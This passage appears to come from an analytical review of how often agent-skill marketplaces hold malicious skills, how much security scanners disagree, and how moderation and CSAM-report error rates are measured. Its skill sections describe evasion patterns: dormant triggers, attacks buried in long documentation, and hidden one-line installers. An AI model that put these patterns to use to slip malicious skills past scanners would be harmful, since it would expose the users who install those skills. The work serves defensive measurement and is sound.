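The 4,130 flagged but unconfirmed skills are the easiest to assess, because the 413 that two researchers reread were a random tenth of them. Besides the 93.2% with dormant triggers, 4.9% were legitimate security tools and 1.9% were attacks that the sandbox had missed. Scaling these shares up gives three possible totals:

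| What counts as malicious | Skills | Share of 98,380 |
|---|---|---|
| confirmed cases | 157 | 0.16% |
| confirmed cases and missed attacks | about 235 | 0.24% |
| confirmed cases, missed attacks and dormant triggers | about 4,080 | 4.2% |

Almost all of the uncertainty is about skills with dormant triggers, such as code that runs only on certain dates or on a company's live servers. Liu and colleagues call these skills "dormant malware" in an appendix. If they are malware, the pattern search was about 95% precise, compared with less than 4% if only the 157 count as malicious.

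The higher figure is open to doubt because ordinary software also contains code that runs only under certain conditions, so an unused branch does not prove bad intent. The team's results are also hard to reconcile. Reviewers had judged most of the 605 unconfirmed skills with suspicious sandbox behaviour (more than 300) to be benign tools, but the sample of 413 implies only about 200 legitimate tools among all 4,130. The true share among these candidates is probably lower than the 93.2% suggests, nearer 0.24% than 4.2%, but only a closer look at the dormant code could confirm this.

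The 94,093 cleared skills are a larger unknown. The team drew 150 of them as the benign half of a test set, reviewed each one and ran it in the sandbox. It replaced 12 after the two reviewers disagreed about them. This was close to a random audit, but the team gave no miss rate. The 12 replacements can't be used to calculate one, because a skill that reviewers disagree about isn't necessarily malicious. Even if all 150 had been benign, the sample would be consistent with up to 2% of the cleared skills being malicious, or about 1,900 skills, which is 12 times the confirmed total.

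The team's claim of 99.6% precision comes from the same test set, which contained 150 benign skills and 150 malicious ones drawn from the 157 that the pipeline had already confirmed. The pipeline averaged 0.6 false alarms per round over five rounds of 60 skills each. With about 30 malicious skills in a round, its precision could be at most 98%, and it wrongly flagged about 2% of benign skills. At that rate, a registry of 98,380 skills would produce nearly 2,000 false alarms, and precision would be about 7%.

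Liu and colleagues describe the 99.6% precision as a 90-fold improvement on Cisco's scanner, which they put at 1.1% or less, but the comparison mixes two base rates. On a test set that is half malicious, a scanner that flagged everything would have a precision of 50%, so 1.1% can only come from a population where malicious skills are rare. Two people independently judged each of the 157 skills, and registry maintainers later removed them all, which is better evidence than this comparison.

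Wang, He and colleagues could still download 57 of the 157 detected skills. When they reran the published pipeline on those, it detected only 6. On their own test set, it caught 9 of 100 malicious skills. They used a newer language model, and some attacks may have depended on servers that had since gone offline, so the original run was probably more sensitive. If the original run also caught only 9% of malicious skills, the true share would be about 1.8%.

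### Precision on a test set and in a marketplace

MalSkills, the detector built by Wang, He and colleagues, was less precise in real use than on a balanced test. In the test, it flagged 92 of 100 malicious skills and 5 of 100 benign ones, a precision of 95%. Across 150,108 skills from seven registries, it flagged 620, of which reviewers confirmed 400 as malicious, a precision of 65%.

The team attributes the drop in precision to the rarity of malicious skills in the registries, but rarity alone should have caused a far larger drop. If the detector had wrongly flagged 5% of benign skills in the registries, it would have raised about 7,500 false alarms and had a precision of around 5%. It raised only 220, so its false-alarm rate was some 30 times lower than on the test set. The benign skills in the test set were popular ones, which probably do more and contain more suspicious-looking commands,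 much as popular Python packages do. Because the false-alarm rate and the base rate both fell in real use, a reader who knew only the test result could not have predicted either the 65% or the 0.27%.

The 0.27% is also a minimum, since the reviewers looked only at flagged skills. The detector missed 8% of the malicious skills in the test set, but those came from known attacks. Its miss rate on new attacks is unknown.

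### Skills, projects and attackers

The share also depends on whether one counts skills or projects. Holzbauer and colleagues found that scanners had flagged 19.3% of skills on skills.sh, but that 45.9% of projects there contained at least one flagged skill. Among projects with a skill installed more than 1,000 times, 61.4% contained a flagged skill, although scanners had flagged only 16.2% of the skills installed that often.

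Larger projects give the scanners more chances to raise a flag. Suppose the 10,000 items on the example platform came from 1,000 publishers with ten items each. The cheap check flags 5.75% of items, so if the flags fell at random, about 45% of publishers would have at least one. A journalist could then call nearly half of the publishers suspicious on a platform where 1% of items are harmful.

Counting attackers instead of skills, by contrast, lowers the share. One actor made 85 of the 157 malicious skills that Liu and colleagues confirmed, using a single template to imitate 85 brands. Without that actor's skills, the share falls from 0.16% to 0.07%. The difference between the two registries in the study also nearly disappears. Malicious skills made up 0.19% of skillsmp.com and 0.08% of skills.rest, but all 85 copies were on skillsmp.com, and removing them lowers its share to 0.07%.

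A few accounts often publish most of the malicious skills. In *MalSkillBench*, Guo, Zeng and colleagues (2026) collected 703 malicious skills from ClawHub. These came from 50 accounts, two of which published 81% of them. The number of malicious skills is a better guide to a user's chance of meeting one, while the number of accounts is a better guide to how many attackers a marketplace faces. Neither measures how many people were harmed, which also depends on how often the skills were installed.

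Copies can inflate the count of malicious skills more than the count of all skills. Wang, He and colleagues recovered 597 known malicious skills from ClawHub's history, but only 100 remained after they removed identical files. Removing duplicates from their general collection cut it by 9%, from 164,778 to 150,108. A team that merges copies will therefore tend to report a lower malicious share than one that doesn't. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues counted a malicious skill again whenever someone republished it under a new name or account, and one party had published more than 40 skills that followed the same pattern.

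The size of the marketplace is uncertain. Holzbauer and colleagues reported 18,412 skills on ClawHub on 9 March 2026. *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* (2026) counted 48,682 in the same month, using a public mirror and without merging near-identical copies. The 230 malicious skills that Wang, He and colleagues confirmed on ClawHub would be 1.2% of the smaller number and 0.5% of the larger.

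Some studies also deliberately sample only part of a marketplace. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) examined 6,309 moderately popular skills. It excluded the most popular skills because they already receive scrutiny, and unused skills because they put no users at risk. This sample is suitable for studying what users are likely to install, but its rates don't describe a whole marketplace. The median publisher contributed one skill to the sample, but one publisher contributed 266.

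### What a reported share needs to state

To interpret a published share, a reader needs its numerator and denominator, when and where the skills were collected, and how copies were counted. A study should define "malicious" in a way that separates deliberate attacks from careless code, and should explain how it classifies security tools. It should also report how many flags people reviewed, how many they left in dispute, and the result of any random audit of cleared skills. Without such an audit, the confirmed share is only a lower bound on the true share. Counting the publishers of the malicious skills shows whether one campaign dominates the result.

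The date of a scan matters because skills can change afterward. Holzbauer and colleagues found 121 skills, one with 2,032 downloads, whose marketplace listings pointed to seven abandoned GitHub addresses that anyone could have taken over. A scan would correctly pass a harmless skill at such an address, and an attacker could replace it the next day. Registries also grow quickly. Liu and colleagues saw 12.6 times as many skills later in 2026 as they had in January.

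Some papers give no malicious share when they have only flags. *ClawHub Security Signals* explicitly declines to estimate one from its three scanners. *Scientific Agent Skills* (2026) describes a library of research skills whose maintainers publish their scan results as scanner output and warn that the totals are not counts of actual vulnerabilities. They also explain a common false alarm, in which a scanner reports possible data theft when a skill reads its own access key and contacts its own service.

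## What does it show when several scanners flag different items?

The share of a marketplace's skills that are flagged depends heavily on the choice of scanners. On ClawHub, scanners that examine the same skills mostly flag different ones. *ClawHub Security Signals* compared three scanners on 67,453 skills, almost all of those on the registry on 31 May 2026. The research team came from the foundation behind OpenClaw and from NVIDIA, which makes one of the scanners.

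VirusTotal passes a skill's files to about 70 antivirus engines and to services that rate the reputation of web addresses. It detects known malware well but can't show whether a skill gives an agent too much power. The registry's static analysis searches code and text, without running any files, for risky patterns such as dangerous commands and exposed passwords, and does so without taking the skill's purpose into account. NVIDIA's SkillSpector uses fixed rules and a language model to check a skill's instructions and declared abilities for risks such as excessive permissions or poorly disclosed behaviour. Its flags are advice about how much damage a skill could do and don't mean that the skill's author did anything wrong.

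| Flagged by | Skills | Share of all skills |
|---|---|---|
| no scanner | 31,853 | 47.2% |
| SkillSpector only | 26,527 | 39.3% |
| VirusTotal only | 1,821 | 2.7% |
| static analysis only | 805 | 1.2% |
| SkillSpector and static analysis | 3,043 | 4.5% |
| SkillSpector and VirusTotal | 2,818 | 4.2% |
| VirusTotal and static analysis | 118 | 0.2% |
| all three | 468 | 0.69% |

Of the 35,600 skills that at least one scanner flagged, 81.9% were flagged by only one. The study measured the overlap between two scanners as the number of skills both flagged divided by the number either flagged, and no pair overlapped by more than 10.4%.

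Some of the disagreement looks larger than it is because the scanners flagged very different shares of the skills. SkillSpector flagged 48.7%, static analysis flagged 6.6%, and the third scanner flagged 7.7%. Even if SkillSpector had flagged every skill that static analysis did, the skills flagged by both would have been only 13.5% of those flagged by either. The actual overlap was 10.4%, and SkillSpector flagged 79% of the skills that static analysis did.

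VirusTotal and static analysis flagged similar numbers of skills, so their overlap could have reached 85%, but it was 6.5%. The sharpest disagreement is therefore between the two scanners that examine the bundled files. VirusTotal mainly recognises known malware, while static analysis matches patterns.

### How the flags compare with the registry's verdicts

ClawHub combines the three results with information about a skill's origin and moderation history, and a language model then gives a final verdict of clean, suspicious or malicious. "Suspicious" means someone should review the skill before trusting it. The table shows how often each scanner flagged the skills in each group.

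| Final verdict | Skills | VirusTotal | Static analysis | SkillSpector | No scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| clean | 41,743 | 4.4% | 3.2% | 32.7% | 63.4% |
| suspicious | 25,504 | 12.7% | 12.0% | 75.3% | 20.9% |
| malicious | 206 | 72.8% | 12.6% | 6.8% | 24.3% |

SkillSpector flagged most of the suspicious skills and hardly any of the malicious ones, while VirusTotal did the reverse. *ClawHub Security Signals* concludes that the tools detect different kinds of problems. On this reading, malware sits mainly in bundled code, which antivirus engines scan, while excessive permissions and poor disclosure appear in the instructions.

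Some cases fit this explanation. One skill copies a user's meeting notes to local files, using the login from an app on the user's computer. SkillSpector gave it the maximum risk score of 100, but the registry judged it clean because its behavior is disclosed. Another skill advertises ways to get past CAPTCHAs and bot detection. The registry labelled it malicious because it is a tool for abuse, although it doesn't necessarily harm the person who installs it.

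The main weakness is that no human checked these verdicts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 produced 99.6% of them, and the registry's review takes the scanner results as input. The 72.8% may therefore partly measure how strongly a VirusTotal warning influences GPT-5.5. SkillSpector also uses a language model, so its agreement with the "suspicious" verdicts could come from biases the two models share, a possibility noted in the study.

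The 6.8% is also odd because SkillSpector flagged 32.7% of clean skills. Malicious skills have instructions too, so even if its flags had nothing to do with malware, it should have flagged roughly the same share of them. It flagged about a fifth of that share. Missing results are one possible explanation. SkillSpector had no usable result for 1,247 skills, and the study counted these as unflagged. If most of the 206 malicious skills were among them, the 6.8% would mainly reflect scans that failed or never ran.

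VirusTotal's flags are also weaker evidence of malware than the bottom row suggests, because only 150 of the 5,225 skills it flagged (2.9%) received a malicious verdict.

### Cohen's kappa and rare flags

Two scanners that rarely flag anything will agree on most items simply because both leave them alone. *Cohen's kappa*, a statistic named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, tries to allow for this:

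kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two scanners would agree if each kept its own flagging rate but picked items at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement equal to chance, and negative for agreement below chance.

VirusTotal and static analysis agreed on 87.4% of skills. At their flagging rates, they would agree on 86.7% by chance, so kappa is (0.874 − 0.867) / (1 − 0.867), or about 0.05. For the three pairs of scanners on ClawHub, kappa ranged from 0.045 to 0.082, which is "slight" agreement on a widely used scale.

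A low kappa doesn't necessarily mean that either check is bad. On the example platform, kappa between the cheap check and the always-correct deep check depends on how common harm is:

| Base rate | Observed agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 87.5% | 50.0% | 0.75 |
| 10% | 93.5% | 80.0% | 0.68 |
| 1% | 94.9% | 93.4% | 0.22 |
| 0.1% | 95.0% | 94.8% | 0.03 |

The cheap check is equally good in every row. As harm becomes rarer, the two checks agree more often, but kappa falls from 0.75 to 0.03. It falls because chance agreement approaches 100%, which leaves only a small gap between chance and perfect agreement, and the cheap check's false alarms account for most of that gap.

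Medical researchers have the same difficulty. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* describes two examiners who gave the same yes-or-no answer for 53 of 60 eyes (88%). They agreed on yes for 52 eyes and no for one, and kappa was 0.18. When the paper rearranged the data so that the 53 agreements were 27 yeses and 26 noes, kappa rose to 0.77.

Critics also dispute how kappa accounts for chance agreement. It treats raters as guessing, which is unrealistic, and *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* notes that it gives no credit when raters agree by correctly recognising the common category. Kappa therefore tends to understate agreement about rare conditions.

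Unequal flagging rates limit kappa too. SkillSpector flags so many more skills than static analysis that their kappa could not have exceeded 0.14, even if SkillSpector had flagged everything static analysis did. Their actual kappa was 0.082, more than half that maximum. The maximum for VirusTotal and static analysis was 0.91, so their kappa of 0.05 does reflect real disagreement about which skills to flag.

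### What low overlap can mean

It is tempting to read low overlap as proof that the scanners complement each other, each finding what the others miss. It is just as easy to conclude that most of the flags must be wrong. The example platform shows why overlap alone supports neither conclusion. Suppose it runs two cheap checks on its 10,000 items, and consider three possibilities:

| The two checks | Flagged by both | Flagged by either | Overlap | Harmful items caught, of 100 |
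|---|---|---|---|---|
| look for the same harm with the usual error rates, and err independently | 89 | 1,061 | 8.4% | 96 |
| look for different harms, 50 items each, and never err | 0 | 100 | 0% | 100 |
| each flag 575 items at random | 33 | 1,117 | 3.0% | about 11 |

In the top row, two decent checks with the same target overlap by only 8.4%, which is within the range on ClawHub. Most of their flags are false alarms, and independent false alarms rarely coincide. Two perfect checks with different targets overlap the least, and useless checks fall in between.

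The overlap is more informative when compared with chance. On ClawHub, each pair of scanners shared 1.3 to 1.7 times as many flags as they would have if both had flagged items at random at the same rates, so the scanners respond to some of the same things, but only weakly.

*Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) reported a more extreme result. A static scanner and a language model together flagged 12,847 skills, but both flagged only 128 (1.0%). If both had examined all of the roughly 31,000 skills in the study, chance would have produced about 480 shared flags. An overlap well below chance suggests that the two tools pick out different kinds of skill, because random errors would not push it that low. The low overlap doesn't show that either tool's flags are correct.

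Low overlap can also arise when scanners classify the same behaviour differently, as they did with the skill that sends voice messages. Gao and colleagues sorted scanner reports by attack mechanism, such as running code or tampering with the software that a skill depends on. Across 317 skills labelled malicious, three scanners reported 828 combinations of skill and mechanism, and 82.4% of them were each reported by only one scanner. In one skill, Cisco's scanner and another called Caterpillar both flagged a command that downloads a program and runs it. Cisco's scanner filed it as a supply-chain attack, while Caterpillar filed it as data theft but described it as remote code execution. The comparison counted these reports as different mechanisms.

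Gao and colleagues also found at least two attack mechanisms in 85.5% of the malicious skills, so two scanners can report different mechanisms in the same attack and both be right.

### A blind test with human reviewers

Finding out which flags are right requires a judgement that doesn't depend on the scanners. In *After the Party*, Xiong and Zhang (2026) obtained one for a small set of ClawHub skills. They used a snapshot from 22 June with results from VirusTotal, static analysis and a scanner based on a language model. All three scanners had examined 61,990 skills, and they disagreed on 23,702.

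Two people with five and seven years of experience in software security each labelled 180 skills without seeing the scanner results, then discussed their disagreements. They decided that 69 of the 180 needed human review. Xiong and Zhang had deliberately sampled rare combinations of flags, so they weighted the results to represent the 276 skills they had sampled from. The table gives the weighted rates, with 95% intervals in brackets.

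| Scanner | Sensitivity | Specificity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| language model | 61.06% (53–70%) | 81.28% (76–87%) | 67.40% (56–78%) |
| VirusTotal | 25.11% (19–31%) | 84.54% (81–88%) | 50.74% (39–63%) |
| static analysis | 21.67% (17–27%) | 95.38% (92–99%) | 74.84% (57–92%) |

Even the most sensitive scanner missed nearly four in ten of the skills that needed review. Among skills that no scanner had flagged, 24.16% by weight needed review, or about 37 of 154. A skill passing all three scanners was therefore only weak evidence that it was safe. Gao and colleagues note that scanners that look for similar mechanisms may miss similar threats, which is a reason to expect this result.

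A rough calculation from the published rates also suggests that VirusTotal and static analysis added little to the language-model scanner in this pool. The rates imply that about 107 of the 276 skills needed review. The language-model scanner flagged 97 skills, about 65 of them correctly. The other two scanners flagged another 25, of which only four or five needed review. Adding them therefore raised sensitivity from 61% to about 65% and produced about 20 more false alarms.

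This result depends on what the reviewers counted as a flag, which was a definite concern about privacy, money or something similar that a person should look at. That is much broader than malware, and closer to what a language-model scanner looks for than to what antivirus engines look for, so the 25% is not VirusTotal's sensitivity to malware. VirusTotal may still add a great deal where the concern is known malicious code, but the test can't show whether it does, because the reviewers did not separate malware from other reasons for review.

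The pool is also a small and unusual part of the registry. Xiong and Zhang needed the exact files behind each scan, so they kept only the 276 of 61,990 skills whose latest version matched an archive from 20 March. These skills had not changed for three months and may differ from the rest. Xiong and Zhang apply their rates only to those 276. Even so, their review is better evidence about the scanners' accuracy than the comparison with GPT-5.5's verdicts, because the reviewers had not seen the results they were testing.

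Xiong and Zhang also interpret low overlap more cautiously than *ClawHub Security Signals* does. They call it ambiguous, because scanners that inspect different features under different rules can disagree for many reasons. *ClawHub Security Signals* attributes the disagreement to what each tool inspects. That is a plausible partial explanation, but it doesn't explain why VirusTotal and static analysis disagree so much about the same files, or why so many of the extra flags in the human test were wrong.

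### When the costlier check is no better

*The Devil Wears Markdown*, from November 2026, tested whether it is safe to trust the more sophisticated scanner when two disagree. It reran Cisco's scanner on the same skills with its optional language model turned on.

| Cisco's scanner | Malicious skills flagged | Sensitivity | Benign skills flagged | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| without the language model | 73 of 80 | 0.91 | 33 of 60 | 0.55 |
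| with the language model | 68 of 80 | 0.85 | 40 of 60 | 0.67 |

The slower, more expensive version missed more attacks and raised more false alarms. A different threshold alone can't explain this, because changing the threshold normally lowers one error rate and raises the other.

The test doesn't show that language models in general make scanners worse, because it used Qwen3:8B, which is small enough to run on a single ordinary graphics card and far weaker than the leading models of late 2026. The two versions also used different decision rules. Without the model, the team counted any alert as a malicious verdict, a threshold they had chosen because it performed well on separate data. With the model, they used the scanner's own verdict of safe or unsafe. That difference may explain some of the decline, and so may chance, since the test included only 140 skills.

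New information helped much more in the same paper. The team gave one system, built around a larger language model, different evidence about the same 140 skills:

| Evidence given to the system | Malicious skills flagged, of 80 | Benign skills flagged, of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| the skill's content | 54 | 21 |
| content and static analysis | 28 | 3 |
| content and sandbox results | 63 | 5 |
| content, static analysis and sandbox results | 68 | 5 |

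Sandbox results lowered both error rates. Static findings on their own made the system much less likely to call anything malicious, so it raised few false alarms but missed 52 attacks. However, a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, ran the skills in the sandbox and recorded any instructions it had refused to follow, so part of the gain may come from that model's judgement and not from watching the skills run.

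Giving a model more text doesn't always help either. Etteib and colleagues also had their judging model read each skill's full text instead of the five selected passages. Of the 131 confirmed malicious skills, it caught 109 from the passages but only 81 from the full text, which was 2.8 times as much input. The difference was greatest for attacks buried in long, innocent-looking documentation.

The two methods complemented each other here. The model caught 50 malicious skills from the selected passages that it missed when it read the full text, and 22 from the full text that it missed when it saw only the passages. In 13 of those 22, the attack was a one-line installer that the software had failed to separate from the surrounding text. People had confirmed that all 131 skills in the sample were malicious, so we know these were real attacks that one method missed, which we could not have learned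 from a count of flags. But the sample came from skills that the scans had already flagged, so it doesn't show how many attacks both methods missed.

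## What does disagreement between filters and human reviewers reveal in content moderation?

Disagreements over agent skills are mostly between software tools. On social platforms, people also check the software's decisions, first as moderators and later on appeal. Disagreements between these reviewers and a filter can show which kinds of post the filter misclassifies. They are less useful for estimating how often it is wrong, because people mainly review posts that a filter has flagged or a user has reported.

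### What each stage can see

A large platform first compares an uploaded photo with known forbidden images, a step called *hash matching*. Software turns the photo into a short digital fingerprint, or hash, and searches a database for a match. Some hashes match only exact copies, while others, including Microsoft's widely used PhotoDNA, also match cropped or resized copies. Hash matching can't detect a new image, and it can't distinguish propaganda from a news report that shows the same picture.

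If nothing matches, a classifier estimates from the picture and text how likely the post is to break a rule. It can catch new material, but it often has little information about who is speaking to whom. A human moderator who has enough time and knows the language can read the surrounding conversation and apply exceptions to the rule. If the platform removes the post, its author can appeal and explain what they meant.

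Users in the EU can then take the dispute to an independent body outside the platform, under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) describes one such body, whose experts decide whether a platform followed its own rules, with reference to human rights. A decision takes 65 days on average.

A later stage doesn't always have more information. When a platform suspends an account, the Centre asks for the last post that supposedly broke the rules, but in the vast majority of cases it doesn't receive it. Some platforms send only the user's profile text, which is of little use.

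### Which decisions reviewers overturn

In the year to March 2026, the Centre reviewed the content in 2,907 disputes and disagreed with the platform in 59% of them. It overturned 52% of decisions to remove a post and 63% of decisions to leave one up. The balance between these two errors varied by policy area:

| Policy area | Removals overturned | Decisions to leave a post up overturned |
|---|---|---|
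| Restricted goods and services | 65 of 100 (65%) | 0 of 19 (0%) |
| Violence and crime | 12 of 20 (60%) | 138 of 183 (75%) |
| Fraud and scams | 19 of 33 (58%) | 36 of 45 (80%) |
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 111 of 229 (48%) | 11 of 18 (61%) |
| Hate speech | 35 of 77 (45%) | 1,006 of 1,433 (70%) |
| Harassment and bullying | 17 of 40 (43%) | 29 of 79 (37%) |

For restricted goods, which include drugs and firearms, every error the Centre found was a removal. That suggests platforms apply the rule too strictly, and a higher threshold for removal might help. For fraud and scams, the Centre overturned most decisions to remove content and most decisions to leave it up. Moving a threshold wouldn't fix both kinds of error, so platforms would need better information or clearer rules. Some of these samples are small. The Centre also doesn't separate decisions made by software from those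 made by moderators, so its percentages aren't error rates for filters.

In individual cases, a first check can miss details that determine whether a post is allowed. Facebook removed an artistic nude by a Czech photographer, who had blurred the nipples as Meta's rules require. A nudity detector could correctly detect the naked person in that photo but miss the exception. TikTok left up a news clip about the war in Ukraine to which someone had added a false AI voiceover of the newsreader. The same words from the real newsreader would have been allowed. After a Liverpool–Galatasaray football match, Instagram users compared Black players to monkeys, and the Centre overturned Meta's decision to leave the posts up in all 20 cases it had reviewed. A filter that doesn't account for whom a comment is about may treat it as a remark about an animal.

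Irony, quotation and reclaimed slurs can cause the opposite error. A joke mocking a racist, a news report quoting him and a friendly exchange between members of the group he insulted may all contain the same slur, used by different speakers for different purposes. The Centre sorts its results by policy and platform, not by cause, so we can't tell from them how often each of these leads to a filter error.

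The Centre overturned 84% of the decisions challenged by digiQ, a Slovak association, compared with 64% for a Polish group and 67% for a Belgian one that reports ethnic hatred in Balkan communities. The vast majority of digiQ's disputes concerned hate speech in Slovak that the platforms' filters had missed or that the platforms had never assessed. Weak filters for a small language would produce this pattern, but so would an association that was good at picking clear violations. A fairer comparison would use random samples of Slovak and English posts.

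### Appeals, reviewed flags and random samples

The Centre overturned 55% of the Facebook removals it reviewed. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts "enforcement precision" at about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, which implies that about 9% of enforcement actions on Facebook are mistaken. The 55% and 9% figures come from different regions and judges, but both could be accurate.

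People are more likely to dispute a removal they think was wrong. At 91% precision, Facebook makes about one mistaken removal for every ten correct ones. The cases the Centre reviewed included about 12 mistaken removals for every ten correct ones. To explain this difference, wrongly removed posts would have to be about 12 times as likely as rightly removed ones to reach the Centre's reviewers. That is plausible, since few people will spend two months defending a post they know broke the rules.

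Platforms also influence which cases the reviewers see. In about two-thirds of the nearly 1,800 removal disputes that the Centre decided, the platform didn't provide the post, so the Centre ruled for the user by default. The true overturn rate for all the removal disputes could be anywhere from 17%, if every removal it couldn't review was correct, to 84%, if every one was wrong. Across all types of dispute, the Centre made 7,378 default decisions, mostly about suspended accounts. It reports these separately, and adding them to the reviewed cases would raise the overturn rate from 59% to 88%.

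A few active complainants can also shift the overall overturn rate. Three organisations together brought more than 1,000 disputes, and hate speech made up two-thirds of the reviewed decisions to leave a post up. The Centre overturned 63% of all such decisions, but 48% of those that didn't involve hate speech.

A platform can avoid this self-selection by having moderators recheck a random sample of the posts it removed. This gives a fair estimate of precision, as far as the moderators are right, but it doesn't measure how many harmful posts the platform missed. The "proactive rate", another measure in Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report*, doesn't either. It is the share of the violating posts Meta acted on that Meta found before users reported them. Suppose the example platform's check catches its usual 80 of 100 harmful items and users report four of the other 20. The proactive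 rate is then 80 out of 84, or 95%. It would also be 95% if the check caught only 20 of the 100 and users reported one of the 80 it missed. A random audit of cleared posts would reveal the difference.

The DSA requires platforms to publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. An error rate based on successful appeals will usually be lower than one based on a recheck of removals, because it counts every unappealed removal as correct. Neither rate includes posts that the automated system should have flagged but didn't.

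### How Meta samples what people see

Meta estimates what it calls *prevalence*, the share of content views that were of violating content. Reviewers label the content that appeared in a random sample of views on Facebook and Instagram. Prevalence therefore measures what users still see after filtering and moderation, not the share of uploads that break the rules.

Counting views gives more weight to posts that reach many people. Suppose the example platform removes its 80 detected harmful items before anyone sees them and keeps the 495 false alarms up. Of the 9,920 items that remain, 20 are harmful. If every remaining item gets 100 views, prevalence is 0.2%. If one of the 20 harmful items gets 100,000 views instead, prevalence rises to 9%, although the filter has made no additional mistakes.

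In Meta's latest figures, the prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% in the last quarter of 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026. Meta credits its use of large language models to close gaps in enforcement. Over the same period, the prevalence of violent and graphic content rose from 0.15–0.16% to 0.20–0.21% on Facebook and from 0.09–0.10% to 0.14–0.15% on Instagram, which Meta attributes to world events.

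At these rates, a simple random sample of 100,000 Facebook views would contain only about 75 views of adult nudity, so slight changes in how reviewers label posts can alter the estimate. In the third quarter of 2025, measured prevalence rose for nudity and violent content on both platforms, and for bullying and harassment on Facebook (Meta, *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025*, 2025). Meta attributed the rise largely to better training and new workflows for reviewers, which changed how they labelled the samples (quoted in The Post Millennial, *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement mistakes*), so users may have seen no more violent content than before.

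Meta is starting to use AI to measure prevalence as well, according to its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), and will include the results in its next reports. AI could label far more views than people can, which would help measure rare violations. But if similar models both remove posts and label the sample, they may miss the same violations. Prevalence would then appear to fall while those violations stayed online. Meta could test for this by having people label part of the sample without seeing the AI's labels.

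### Meta's fall in mistaken removals

In January 2025, Meta loosened its hate-speech rules and announced that it would try to make fewer moderation mistakes. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* describes the first results. Meta said it had halved its mistakes and that prevalence was largely unchanged for most problem areas, though violent content, bullying and harassment had increased on Facebook. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) reports that enforcement mistakes in the US fell by more than 75%.

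The fall in the number of mistakes doesn't show that the filters became more accurate, because Meta was also removing less content. If the example platform switched off its check, its 495 false alarms would disappear without the check getting any better, and users would be worse off because the platform would miss all 100 harmful items.

Prevalence helps to show whether Meta's reduction in mistakes led it to miss more violations. Most prevalence measures stayed flat, which is some evidence that it didn't, at least where the rules stayed the same. Where Meta loosened a rule, some posts no longer count as violations, so prevalence could stay flat even if users saw more of them. The later change in labelling also makes longer comparisons difficult. The published prevalence of violent content on Facebook has roughly tripled since the end of 2024, from a little over 0.06%, but reviewers were retrained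 during that period.

Meta also said in 2025 that it had mistakenly removed less than 0.1% of all content posted. This figure isn't directly comparable to the error rate of about 9%, which is a share of only the content Meta acted on.

### Reports of child sexual abuse material

Platforms send suspected child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), an American organisation that passes reports to police around the world. Germany's federal police, the BKA, received 205,728 of these reports in 2024. Of these, 106,353 (52%) were relevant under German criminal law, according to a joint statement by the interior ministry, the BKA and the national commissioner on child abuse (BMI, BKA and UBSKM, 2025). In 2023, the BKA received 180,287 reports, of which 89,336 (50%) were relevant, according to a paper from the German parliament (Bundestag, 2025).

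The share of reports that are criminally relevant has stayed near half. *Weiterhin massenhaft Hinweise auf Kindesmissbrauch* (Meister, 2026) reported in June that the BKA was still receiving more than 500 reports a day, and that only slightly more than half were criminally relevant. Donata Vogtschmidt, a Left Party member of parliament, called almost half of them *Falschmeldungen* (false reports) and objected to the intrusion into minors' private lives.

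A "false report" here can mean either that the software mistook a harmless picture for a forbidden one, or that it matched the picture correctly but possessing or sending it may not be a crime in Germany. For example, German law exempts some sexual images that teenagers make with consent for their own private use. Better matching software would prevent false matches but wouldn't reduce the number of correct matches to pictures that are legal in Germany.

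Companies that scan for this material under EU rules must report their error rates to the European Commission. They calculate them in different ways, as three of the figures for 2024 show:

| Company | Error rate | What the company counts as an error |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 0.54% (10 of 1,834) | a hash match that a human reviewer did not confirm |
| Meta | 0.12% (about 1,800 of 1.5 million) | an item or account restored after an appeal |
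| Yubo, a social app for young people | 13% | a case flagged as grooming on which moderators took no action |

Meta's reported error rate is accurate only if every decision without a successful appeal was correct. Users appealed about 76,900 of its 1.5 million decisions, and Meta reversed 2.3% of those, about 20 times the reported rate. The 2.3% isn't the true error rate either, because people who appeal aren't a random sample. Google's rate is better evidence because people checked the software's matches, but it covers only known images.

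These rates suggest that false matches explain only a small part of the German figure. About 1,100 of the 205,728 reports would be false matches at Google's rate, and about 27,000 at Yubo's. The BKA judged 99,375 reports not criminally relevant, so most of those were probably true matches or reports with some other problem. This estimate is rough because neither company measured its error rate on the reports sent to Germany, and other services may have worse filters.

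PhotoDNA's tested false-match rate is lower still, at no more than 1 in 50 billion. Microsoft checked about 21 billion items in 2023 and 2024, so one would expect less than one false match, but it reported reversing decisions on 34 items. Some may have involved legal images that someone had wrongly added to the database, or mistakes later in the process. A test of the matching software would not reveal either problem.

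New material is harder to detect. Thorn, a non-profit that makes a classifier for it, says the classifier can reach 99% precision with a false-positive rate of 0.1%. By Bayes' rule, both figures can hold only where at least 9% of the files are abuse material. The share in ordinary traffic is far lower. Microsoft identified fewer than three items per million as abuse material, while a false-positive rate of 0.1% would add 1,000 false flags per million. A company using a classifier with that error rate would need human review before reporting anyone.

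Defenders of scanning point to the investigations it starts. Agence Europe's *Europol fears a sharp slowdown in investigations into online child sexual abuse* reports that Europol, the EU's police agency, processed 1.1 million NCMEC files for 24 European countries in 2025 and considers this material crucial. The German detectives' union BDK argues that the decisive leads come from private messages, email and cloud storage, where users are unlikely to report the material themselves. heise online's *Sexual abuse* quotes BKA president Holger Münch, who also defended the reports, as saying that 75% of leads identify a suspect.

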